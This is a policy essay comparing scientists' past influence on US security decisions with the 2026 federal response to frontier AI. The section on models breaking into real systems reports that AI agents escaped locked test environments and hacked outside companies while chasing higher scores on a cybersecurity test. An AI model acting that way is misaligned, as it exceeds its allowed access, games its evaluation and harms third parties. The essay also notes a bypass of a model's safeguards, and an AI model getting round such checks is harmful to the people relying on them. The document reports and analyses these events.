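On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The scientist most closely associated with the decision is Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist. He had publicly encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). He also knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard. The foundation says they discussed the subject after running into each other at an airport.

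Meselson also wrote papers and circulated them privately. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a 13-page paper from September 1969 on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war. He argued that the United States already had nuclear weapons, so developing biological weapons, which are relatively cheap, would mostly show weaker countries how to threaten it.

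Many officials had their own reasons to agree. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather, and can infect the attacker's own troops. The United States could already deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability, but Defense Secretary Melvin Laird himself asked for a review in spring 1969, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The Nixon Foundation says Nixon's advisers overwhelmingly concluded that the weapons were unnecessary. Nixon turned the research centre at Fort Detrick over to cancer research.

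Historians usually attribute the decision to the weapons' low military value and public anger about chemical warfare. The Army's testing of nerve gas in Utah was blamed for killing thousands of sheep in 1968, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn criticism abroad. Meselson's influence is hard to separate from these causes. He had access to officials and his argument fits the decision, but Laird's request suggests that a review would have happened without him. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. That leaves less evidence about their motives, and may also mean that they didn't consider it much of a sacrifice.

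The case for Meselson's influence is stronger for a smaller decision. Nixon's announcement left open whether the military could keep *toxins*, poisons that living things produce but that chemists can sometimes make too. In January 1970 Meselson circulated a paper titled "What Policy for Toxins?", and the next month Nixon gave them up as well. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, gives him sole credit. That is probably too generous, because keeping toxins would have made Nixon's promise about germs look insincere. But few senior officials had thought about this technical question, so one well-informed person could have a lot of influence on it.

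Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same or agree to inspections. A treaty banning the weapons opened for signature in 1972, and most countries eventually joined, but it had no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Nixon's decision did not restrain the United States' main rival, but it was still defensible because the country lost little by giving up weapons it didn't need.

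### Nuclear winter, 1983 to 1985

In December 1983 five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a paper in Science that predicted how smoke and dust from a nuclear war would change the climate. They estimated that much of the northern hemisphere could be nearly dark and below freezing for months. Sagan made much the same case to the public and to the foreign policy establishment. In a short film that Retro Report excerpts, he warned that human extinction "would be a real possibility". In Foreign Affairs, which many officials read, he called for cutting the world's arsenals to fewer than 1,000 weapons, a level at which he thought nuclear winter was very unlikely, as Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) recounts.

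Congress ordered the Pentagon to assess the 1983 finding that smoke from a major nuclear war could cool the planet, and to explain what it meant for policy. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger 1985) accepted that such cooling was possible but said that nobody could predict how large it would be. Some of Defense Secretary Weinberger's scientific objections were reasonable. The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and did not separate land from ocean, although the oceans would soften the cooling. Pentagon-funded researchers had also estimated that fires outside cities would produce 30 to 300 times less smoke than the original paper had assumed.

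Weinberger did not use these doubts to dismiss nuclear winter. He argued that the possibility of it made preventing nuclear war even more important, and that the administration's existing programmes were the way to do so:

- New missiles were more accurate and could carry smaller warheads, which would start fewer fires.
- A freeze on new weapons would stop that improvement.
- Missile defence might reduce the climate effects more than any arms cuts Moscow was likely to accept soon.

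Sagan and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, argued about the report before Congress that March. The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study* reports that Sagan would have given it a D, or perhaps a C minus, as a student paper. Perle said he wouldn't even give Sagan's testimony an F. He insisted the best protection against nuclear winter was an effective deterrent. He also rejected Sagan's idea of a joint study with Soviet scientists, who he said let politics taint their findings.

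A hypothetical example shows why the same finding could support both men. Suppose a nuclear war would do 100 units of harm without a nuclear winter and 1,000 with one, and the chance of war is 1%. Modernising the arsenal lowers that chance to 0.8%. Cutting to Sagan's level would prevent a nuclear winter, but officials fear it would double the chance of war to 2%.

| | Expected cost if nuclear winter is impossible | Expected cost if large arsenals would cause one |
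|---|---|---|
| Keep the present arsenal | 1 | 10 |
| Modernise it | 0.8 | 8 |
| Cut to Sagan's level | 2 | 2 |

Weinberger was right that nuclear winter strengthens the case for deterrence, because the benefit of modernising rises from 0.2 to 2. But the case for deep cuts gains much more. If *q* is the chance that large arsenals would cause a nuclear winter, cuts are better when

0.008 × (100 + 900*q*) > 2,

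or when *q* is above about 17%. Uncertainty about the science was therefore not enough to justify leaving the strategy alone. The Pentagon's own science advisers said that they could no more rule out months of freezing than they could rule out no effect at all.

The official's better reply was that the Soviet Union would never agree to cuts that deep. The Reagan administration was proposing to limit each side to 5,000 long-range missile warheads, far above Sagan's level. Weinberger wrote that the cuts achievable in the near term probably couldn't significantly reduce the consequences of a large nuclear war. If he was right, most of the gain in the bottom row was out of reach. As with the earlier official who preferred to race, the two sides could agree on the danger but disagree about what the remedy would achieve.

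Missile defence was a weaker answer. A 1985 report for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's main office for studying the effects of nuclear weapons, found that smoke and dust could blind the defence system's sensors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, the report also said that shooting down incoming warheads could make a nuclear winter less likely, but that the system could make one more likely if the attacked country retaliated massively.

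The scientists won money for research. *Nuclear Winter*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, put the funding at $6.6 million for 1986 and said the administration considered any change of policy premature. In 2023, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the US military, judged that the idea of nuclear winter had had very little impact, if any, on American nuclear strategy. It may have mattered more in Moscow. Mikhail Gorbachev said after leaving office that Soviet and American scientists' work on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus for him to act.

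### Climate change as a "threat multiplier"

For years climate scientists had argued in public that climate change harms people and nature. In 2007 eleven retired American generals and admirals presented it as a security problem. Their report for the research organisation CNA called climate change a "threat multiplier" because drought, floods and food shortages would make unstable countries more dangerous. The report was public, but its arguments and its writers' military experience made it well suited to a Pentagon audience.

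The argument about climate change could help military officials with practical problems. Rising seas threatened naval bases such as Norfolk in Virginia, and troops in Iraq and Afghanistan were dying while guarding fuel convoys. In 2010 the Pentagon included climate change in its main review of defence strategy, and in 2014 it published a plan for adapting its bases, training and supplies. It also invested in solar power and equipment that used less fuel. These measures protected the armed forces from the effects of climate change and made them more efficient, but did little about the cause, since the military produces only a small share of the country's emissions.

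The security argument did little to change national emissions policy. Supporters used it to promote a 2009 bill to cap greenhouse gases, which passed the House of Representatives but died in the Senate. American emissions did fall after 2007, largely because power companies replaced coal with cheap natural gas. In 2022 Congress passed large clean energy subsidies, which supporters promoted mostly as a way to create jobs and cut energy bills, but it cut back much of them in 2025. That year Hegseth also ended much of the Pentagon's climate work.

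An article in Think Global Health, a health policy website, concludes that the security argument for cutting emissions became orthodox in Washington but did not lead to adequate or consistent action. It attributes this to partisan division and renewed rivalry between major powers, which made shared problems a lower priority. It finds a similar failure on pandemics. The big American programme against HIV/AIDS in Africa did better, but its supporters combined the security argument with a humanitarian one.

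We can't tell from this history whether the security argument for limiting emissions failed or just wasn't enough. The fossil fuel industry opposed limits, and the argument may have persuaded a few legislators without producing a majority. But the case is evidence against the idea that advocates mainly need better messengers. Retired generals and admirals made the argument and the Pentagon listened, but it had no authority over power stations or cars.

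### Four conditions

The disputes differed in how well restraint suited the military, how officials expected rivals to respond, whether anyone could verify restraint, and how much access the scientists had to the person making the decision.

| | Atomic bomb | Biological weapons | Nuclear winter | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with military interest | Low | High | Low for deep cuts, high for new weapons | High for bases, low for national emissions |
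| Rival's expected response | Build a bomb anyway | Mattered little, given nuclear deterrence | Refuse deep cuts or exploit them | Keep emitting |
| Ability to verify restraint | Poor | Poor | Fair for missiles, poor for warheads | Fair |
| Access to the top | Very good for Bohr, poor later | Good, through Kissinger | Mostly through Congress and the press | Good at the Pentagon, uneven elsewhere |
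| Result | No control | US programme ended | Research, same strategy | Military adaptation, little change in emissions policy |

The outcomes best fit the explanation that scientists influenced officials when their goals overlapped with military interests. The scientists succeeded when officials had little use for the weapon, and in the climate case the Pentagon adopted the measures that helped it do its job. In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) similarly argues on theoretical grounds that efforts to protect humanity will succeed only if states see them as serving their own national security.

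Access to officials seems to help, but Bohr's experience shows that it isn't enough. A rival's expected response mattered less when the United States could safely give something up on its own. This also explains why the one success came without any way to verify restraint, since verification matters most when officials would be giving up something valuable.

But four cases can't prove a rule, especially when only one of them was a clear success. If we score each case yes or no on some irrelevant condition by tossing a coin, the condition has a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four results perfectly. With 20 such conditions to choose from, the chance that at least one matches is

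1 − (15/16)²⁰ ≈ 72%.

Nixon was also the only Republican president among the main decision-makers before 1980, but that fact alone supports few conclusions. The judgements in the table rely partly on hindsight. For example, it is easier to say that biological weapons had little military value after the United States gave them up, although officials did say so at the time.

Other cases would fit the pattern less well. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on missile defences, although many of their own military officials wanted the defences. Scientists had campaigned against these systems, and satellites could help each side check on the other. Verification and a rival's consent may therefore be able to make up for a lack of military interest. I chose the four cases because they show scientists and security officials in direct disagreement, and other cases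 might have made a different condition look decisive.

### Where AI fits

AI most resembles the atomic bomb in its military value. Officials in both cases feared a rival's progress and depended on experts who disagreed. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country gains less from additional nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. This makes it harder to argue for restraint. AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear tests, and it already has enormous civilian value, while civilian atomic power was only a hope in 1946.

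The other big difference is ownership. The American government owned the bomb and the factories that made it, so Truman could offer to hand them over. Private companies own the most capable AI models, and a president who wanted to make a similar offer to China would first have to persuade or compel those companies to take part. But a company can slow down without the president's permission, which no atomic scientist could do with the Manhattan Project.

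Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons is advocates' most hopeful precedent, but it doesn't fit frontier AI as a whole. The military hardly wanted biological weapons, whereas the Pentagon credits AI with helping it strike thousands of targets. The comparison works better for particular uses of AI. Commanders may see little to gain from letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, or from a public chatbot that can help terrorists make a pathogen. The United States could give up these uses without waiting for a rival to do the same, as it did with biological weapons.

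The nuclear winter dispute shows how an official might accept everything an advocate says about loss of control and still want to develop AI faster. The official could argue that because a badly built system could be catastrophic, careful Americans should build theirs first. Repeating the warning would then only strengthen that argument. AI advocates have one advantage over Sagan, because nobody could test nuclear winter without a nuclear war. Researchers can test whether today's AI systems disobey instructions, and companies can learn from small failures before a large one.

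The climate case is closest to AI in who creates the danger. Private businesses emit greenhouse gases while making useful products, and they resist limits on those emissions. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the government could regulate them much more easily than millions of vehicles and power stations. But the Pentagon could also respond to AI as it did to climate change, when it protected its bases from rising seas. It could test its own AI systems and defend its own networks while the companies went on building more dangerous models.

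## How a powerful model and a run of incidents moved Washington in 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration was removing rules on AI. By the summer of 2026 it was asking companies to hand over their most capable models before release, and it had issued an order that led one company to switch off two models for all its customers. Advocates had been warning about AI the whole time, so their arguments alone can't explain why policy changed when it did.

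### Problems, proposals and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments suddenly take up ideas that have been around for years. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy, he argued that three conditions must hold at the same time. Officials must see a situation as a problem they should act on. Somebody must already have worked out a proposal that looks feasible. And the politics must be favourable, which depends on who is in office, the public mood and what organised interests will tolerate. Kingdon called the short period when all three conditions hold a *policy window*.

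Suppose officials worry about a problem one month in four, the politics are favourable one month in three, and a workable proposal exists half the time. If these are independent, they coincide in

1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24

of all months, or one month every two years. An advocate who always has a proposal ready doubles that to one month a year, without changing anyone's mind.

A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible event that draws officials' attention to a problem and opens a short chance to change policy. Kingdon thought such events seldom work on their own, and that usually they confirm a worry officials already have or several happen close together. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's effect depends heavily on whether an organised group is ready to use it. Scientists and engineers had proposals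 for Congress after an earthquake, but no comparable group did after hurricanes. Birkland also classed events as focusing events if they did little damage but revealed that much worse could happen.

Kingdon's model is easy to apply in hindsight, because anyone who knows that a policy passed can say the window was open. It is more useful for comparing two problems under the same government. In 2026, cyberattack and loss of control both came before the president within a few months, and he treated them differently.

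### A proposal without a problem

Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, and three days later signed his own, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that the revocation ended a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of companies' safety tests. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, complained of a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

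In Kingdon's terms, a proposal was available. Biden's officials had already tried having the government test models before release, and the institute that ran the tests still existed under a new name. But Trump's officials didn't think there was a problem for testing to solve.

In February 2026, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told The New York Times that "the political winds have shifted in our direction" (quoted in Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). But the White House had not yet changed its position. In April, Axios reported that Trump officials were still pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency.

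### Mythos and the banks

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had learned on its own to find and exploit security holes in widely used software. Axios reported that some of the holes had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave only about 40 technology companies access to the model.

That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of several of the largest US banks about the danger. Those present included the chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Bessent and Powell could act so quickly because Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the release. It also helped that many of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry meeting,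 according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

Bessent wasn't directly responsible for testing AI, but he was accountable for the banking system. He had reason to worry about a tool that could let thieves into a bank, whether or not he accepted any theory of superintelligence. In terms of Singer's formula, the hackers' intent was already high, and Mythos raised their capability.

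He also had evidence that the government could check for itself. Platformer reports that the NSA used Mythos to look for security flaws in Microsoft's products. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by May 22. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that total, but software makers can independently confirm each flaw.

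Bessent's concerns then reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who seldom handled AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that she took them seriously and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, even though the Pentagon was fighting the company in court. Wiles and Bessent met Amodei in person. By then the Treasury and other agencies wanted to use Mythos. One official complained in Axios' *Scoop* that Anthropic was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", but admitted that the approach was working.

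Anthropic therefore influenced officials partly by warning them and partly by owning something they wanted, a combination few campaign groups could copy. Klare notes that experts expected other companies, including Chinese ones, to have similar models soon, so the Treasury would probably have become alarmed even without Anthropic's briefings, though later.

In early May the administration was discussing a formal government review of new models, an idea it had rejected a year earlier. On May 5, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026).

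### Ninety days become thirty

Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22. The differences help show who had influence at the end of the drafting.

The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. The signed order allows up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, so they got most of the reduction they sought.

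That match alone is weak evidence of influence, but Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reports that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that a three-month review could slow American companies while China raced ahead. Sacks had left his White House job but could still reach the president directly. The officials who wrote the draft had preferred 90 days, so this is one of the year's clearer cases of outside influence.

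The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the NSA's director decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA and other agencies develop a classified test for this. Companies can then volunteer their models for government access and work with officials to choose which partners get them early. Trump specified that none of this authorises compulsory licensing.

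The classified test measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that evaded its operators but was mediocre at hacking, or one that could help design a pathogen.

Trump also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which normally protects civilian networks, got a consulting role. Trump told its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, to make defensive tools easier to get for operators such as community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities. The choice of the Treasury for a software job is a good clue that worry about banks had moved officials more than any general argument about AI had.

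### Whose control?

Concern about loss of control had slightly more influence on the national security memorandum that Trump signed on June 5, which includes requirements an advocate could have written. AI in the security agencies must be "steerable" and "controllable", and controllability means being able to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. Agencies must also prioritize research on both qualities.

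But it applies to the government's own systems, and the research has to serve military and intelligence missions. The same policy section requires the agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. Much of the "control" in the memorandum is therefore the government's control over its suppliers. Those requirements do not address a model that escapes from a company's servers.

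Readers disagreed about whether the memorandum called for more caution. Klare thought it did, because it demanded rigorous testing. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC said Trump was paying lip service to constitutional rights.

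Part of this disagreement comes from different baselines. Klare compared the memorandum with Trump's 2025 orders, which had mostly removed restrictions, while Small Wars Journal compared it with the Biden memorandum it replaced. The new memorandum can be more cautious than Trump's earlier orders and still less cautious than Biden's memorandum.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 10 Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. He wanted tests for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could bring on the other three sooner.

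Two days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The department was using its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone.

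The government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given only verbal evidence, and the technique uncovered a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the letter contained no details an outsider could use to check either side's account.

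The warning had come from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Just Security, which cites The Wall Street Journal. His point of contact was again Bessent. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so Jassy was speaking against one of his company's interests. Calvert's argument about biased advisers suggests that officials were right to pay attention to Jassy, but not that they should have acted before checking his claims.

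Politics inside the administration also mattered. Some colleagues had regarded Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, as a liability. Axios quotes a senior official praising him afterwards: "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem." An official who wants to regain influence has a reason to act boldly, regardless of the evidence.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release and to set up research teams to keep the models in line with government priorities (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which would have been difficult while the government might switch off its main product at any time. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6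 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Cooperation was voluntary under the June 2 order, but by the end of the month refusing looked risky.

Yann LeCun, who had long accused Amodei of fearmongering, wrote that "one reaps what one sows". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, but called the government's action a significant escalation in political control over computing.

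Amodei had helped persuade officials that Anthropic's models were a security matter, but he couldn't choose how they responded. Anthropic wanted a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a fair, transparent process. But officials tend to use whatever tools are ready in a policy window. They already had export controls, and a new law would have taken months at best.

### Models break into real systems

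On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said OpenAI had paused its model training because of the breach.

More cases followed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar incidents involving Meta's and Google's models.

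These were plain cases of loss of control, but they didn't involve a foreign enemy, and the victims were mostly private companies.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi gives the full text and counts 1,224 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Someone who compared the list with LinkedIn's staff numbers estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's, and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's.

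The signatories asked the US government to work with other countries on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They wanted countries to be able to slow down together later, but didn't call for a slowdown now (Fortune, 2026). This wording helped attract senior people who would never have signed a call for a pause. Nate Soares thought the request was too soft, objecting that nobody would keep a bridge open if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

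The letter reached officials soon after a focusing event, and its signatories understood the technology and worked for companies that would lose sales in a slowdown. Altman also told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. But the signatories acknowledged that the tools didn't exist yet, so after the summer incidents advocates could mainly offer officials a research project. After Mythos, by contrast, officials could order software repairs and revive Biden's testing scheme.

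The incidents did get attention. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails. Curi's *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reports that the White House had finished a framework for reviewing some frontier models but had not published it. The June order had required such a framework within 60 days, by August 1, so the framework was more a response to Mythos than to OpenAI's breach.

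Officials were also arguing about whether to create an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-run body that polices American stockbrokers. Sacks opposed it. The Commerce Department and the White House science office were competing for influence over AI policy too, although a White House spokesperson called that "fake news". The administration was still debating whether to create its own regulator in early September, when it urged other governments at a G20 meeting not to set up new ones for AI.

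### The hoax and the split

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning spread quickly through Washington. Yet Basu (2026) judged in *Washington's AI paralysis* that agreement on federal AI regulation was almost unimaginable that year.

On September 13 Trump accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he called the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity a "HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

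Trump's advisers disagreed about regulating AI. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which summarises The Atlantic's reporting, lists Wiles and Bessent as open to regulation and Lutnick as opposed. 沈's *黃仁勳、祖克柏聯手擋監管！白宮驚爆AI內鬥* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Wall Street Journal article, also describes two camps and adds that the risk of AI escaping control had alarmed senior White House officials. Others worried privately that AI could destabilise the economy, according to Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), which relies on The New York Times.

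These accounts are second-hand and rely on anonymous sources, who may have wanted to help their own side. If they are roughly right, the two officials willing to regulate AI in September, Bessent and Wiles, were the same two who had been alarmed in April by the danger to banks. Their worry about one sector may have made them more receptive to broader worries about AI. Lutnick fits this pattern less well. He imposed the year's toughest restriction in June, but three months later he wanted the government to stay out of the way, so his June letter probably did not come from a general belief that AI needs oversight.

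Trump mostly listened to the other camp. People who already thought that safety advocates were running a campaign could cite Coxon's warnings as evidence. The hosts of All-In, a podcast that Sacks co-presents, spent much of an episode describing the alarm as an orchestrated effort by "doomers". Days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, interrupted an interview at the podcast's conference to take a call from Trump, who dismissed fears of AI catastrophe to loud approval from the audience. Vice President Vance voiced suspicion about why AI companies suddenly wanted rules.

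Political pressures also pushed the other way. Data centres had become unpopular enough to be an issue in the midterm elections, and polls showed wide public concern about AI. But a local dispute over electricity gives security officials no guidance on what to do about an AI agent that escapes from a test. Basu found that people inside the AI companies feared that warnings about catastrophe would come to seem like opposition to Trump. In Kingdon's terms, the political conditions for acting on the problem got worse just as it became more visible.

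### An accord and its auditors

On September 29 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI and doesn't refer here to machines far more capable than people.

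The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vance praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

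The simplest explanation for why an administration that had called AI doom a hoax made an accord is that the two camps compromised. Bessent and Wiles got written commitments, and opponents of regulation got a document that created no new regulator. The accord also gave Trump an answer for worried voters. No public account of the negotiations shows which of these mattered most, and the incidents and the employees' letter may also have contributed.

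On December 3 the White House set deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards. Until the standards are set, an auditor can report whether a company follows its own rules, but not whether those rules are adequate.

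### What advocates asked for and what they got

Amodei and the July signatories made specific requests, which makes a comparison possible.

| Request | Closest measure by early December |
|---|---|
| Mandatory outside tests for cyber risk | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days, with a classified cyber test |
| Mandatory outside tests for biological weapons | Voluntary Commerce Department tests for misuse |
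| Mandatory outside tests for loss of control | Research on control for security agencies; company auditors under the Accord |
| A legal process for blocking unsafe releases | An export control letter, lifted after 18 days |
| US support for international tools to pace AI | None in the June order or memorandum |

Officials came closest to granting the requests about hacking, but they made cooperation voluntary, whereas Amodei had wanted it to be compulsory. Trump's November agreement with Xi did not affect the pace of AI development.

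Other advocates wanted different things, from a complete ban on superintelligence to rules against discrimination, so the table tests only one fairly moderate agenda. A match in the table also doesn't show influence. For example, the May testing agreements came before Amodei's June essay, so they can't have been a response to it.

### Why hacking moved policy first

The executive order came 56 days after Anthropic revealed Mythos, and the Accord came 70 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The two responses differed more in content than in speed. The government gave itself work to do after Mythos, with a test, a clearinghouse and an agency in charge of each, but after the break-ins it mostly asked companies to supervise themselves.

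The Treasury called in the bankers in April even though Mythos had not attacked anyone. If officials responded only to harm, they would have reacted more strongly in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies.

Several factors may explain why officials responded more readily to Mythos than to warnings about loss of control. Mythos threatened banks, which were Bessent's responsibility. The danger came from criminals and foreign governments, which security agencies already watch. Officials could repair software without slowing down any AI company, so the remedy didn't help China. Advocates' proposed remedies for loss of control would have delayed companies or cost them money, and no cabinet member was responsible for the problem.

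Timing may also account for some of it. Kingdon thought a window can close when officials feel they have dealt with a problem. By July, officials had an order, a memorandum and a promise of early access from Anthropic. Opponents had also had months to organise, and the midterm elections were closer. We can't test how much timing mattered by reversing the order of the incidents.

The two risks also overlap somewhat. An AI agent that breaks into a company without permission is both a loss of control and a cyberattack, so officials could treat it as a cybersecurity problem, a category they already had. Klare lists rogue behaviour by models among the reasons for the change in June. It may have influenced officials, but the order contains no measures aimed at it and a great many aimed at hackers.

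An advocate worried about loss of control could use the overlap between that concern and officials' concern about hacking. The NSA is already building a test for cyber capabilities, and it could also test whether a model stays inside its test environment. Officials who care only about hacking would have a reason to want that, since an agent that breaks out can attack the same networks a criminal can.

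### Was it about safety?

A less flattering reading of the year is that the government wanted access to powerful models and control over the companies that built them, and used safety as an excuse.

Some of the evidence fits this well. The June order gives the NSA an early look at the best hacking tools in the country, and the memorandum is meant to stop suppliers from withholding AI from the military. When the White House opposed wider access to Mythos in the spring, it cited security, but according to Platformer it also worried that Anthropic wouldn't have enough computing power left for government customers. Anthropic denied that there was a shortage. The company that Commerce cut off in June was the one that had defied the Pentagon, and it got its models back as it promised closer cooperation.

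Platformer also raised the fear that officials could use a review to punish models they considered "woke" or to extract favours. Just Security noted a suspicion that senior officials were picking favourites. It also pointed out the irony that, within a week of telling agencies that no supplier should be able to cut off the American military, the administration had made Anthropic cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to protect their own systems.

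Other evidence doesn't fit that explanation. If the government had cared only about access, it probably wouldn't have settled for 30 days when its own draft had asked for 90. Helping community banks and rural hospitals fix their software gives Washington no power over AI companies. Officials also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, which suggests the June restrictions weren't only revenge on Anthropic, though officials may still have wanted power over the whole industry.

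The same person can also have both motives. An NSA official who sees Mythos find security flaws in American networks has equally good reasons to want the model and to keep it from everyone else. The case for a power motive is strongest for the memorandum's rules on suppliers and the June 12 letter, and weakest for the software clearinghouse.

Because the NSA's test is classified, outsiders can't tell whether the agency treats companies the president likes the same way as those he doesn't. The agency could make this easier to judge, without revealing secrets, by publishing how many models it has examined from each company and how many it found to be over the threshold.

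## Whether public opinion reaches security policy

An advocate who can't persuade a security official can persuade voters instead. The voters then press the president and Congress, who give orders to the agencies. This can work even if nobody at the Pentagon changes their mind. Congress can also give orders that the president opposes. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, but it became law after two thirds of each chamber voted to override him.

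Several things can keep public concern about AI from affecting security policy. Voters may worry about AI but vote on other issues, or stay loyal to a leader who dismisses the worry. Politicians may misjudge what voters want. And because security agencies do much of their work in secret, voters often can't tell whether anyone followed their wishes.

### Most Americans are worried

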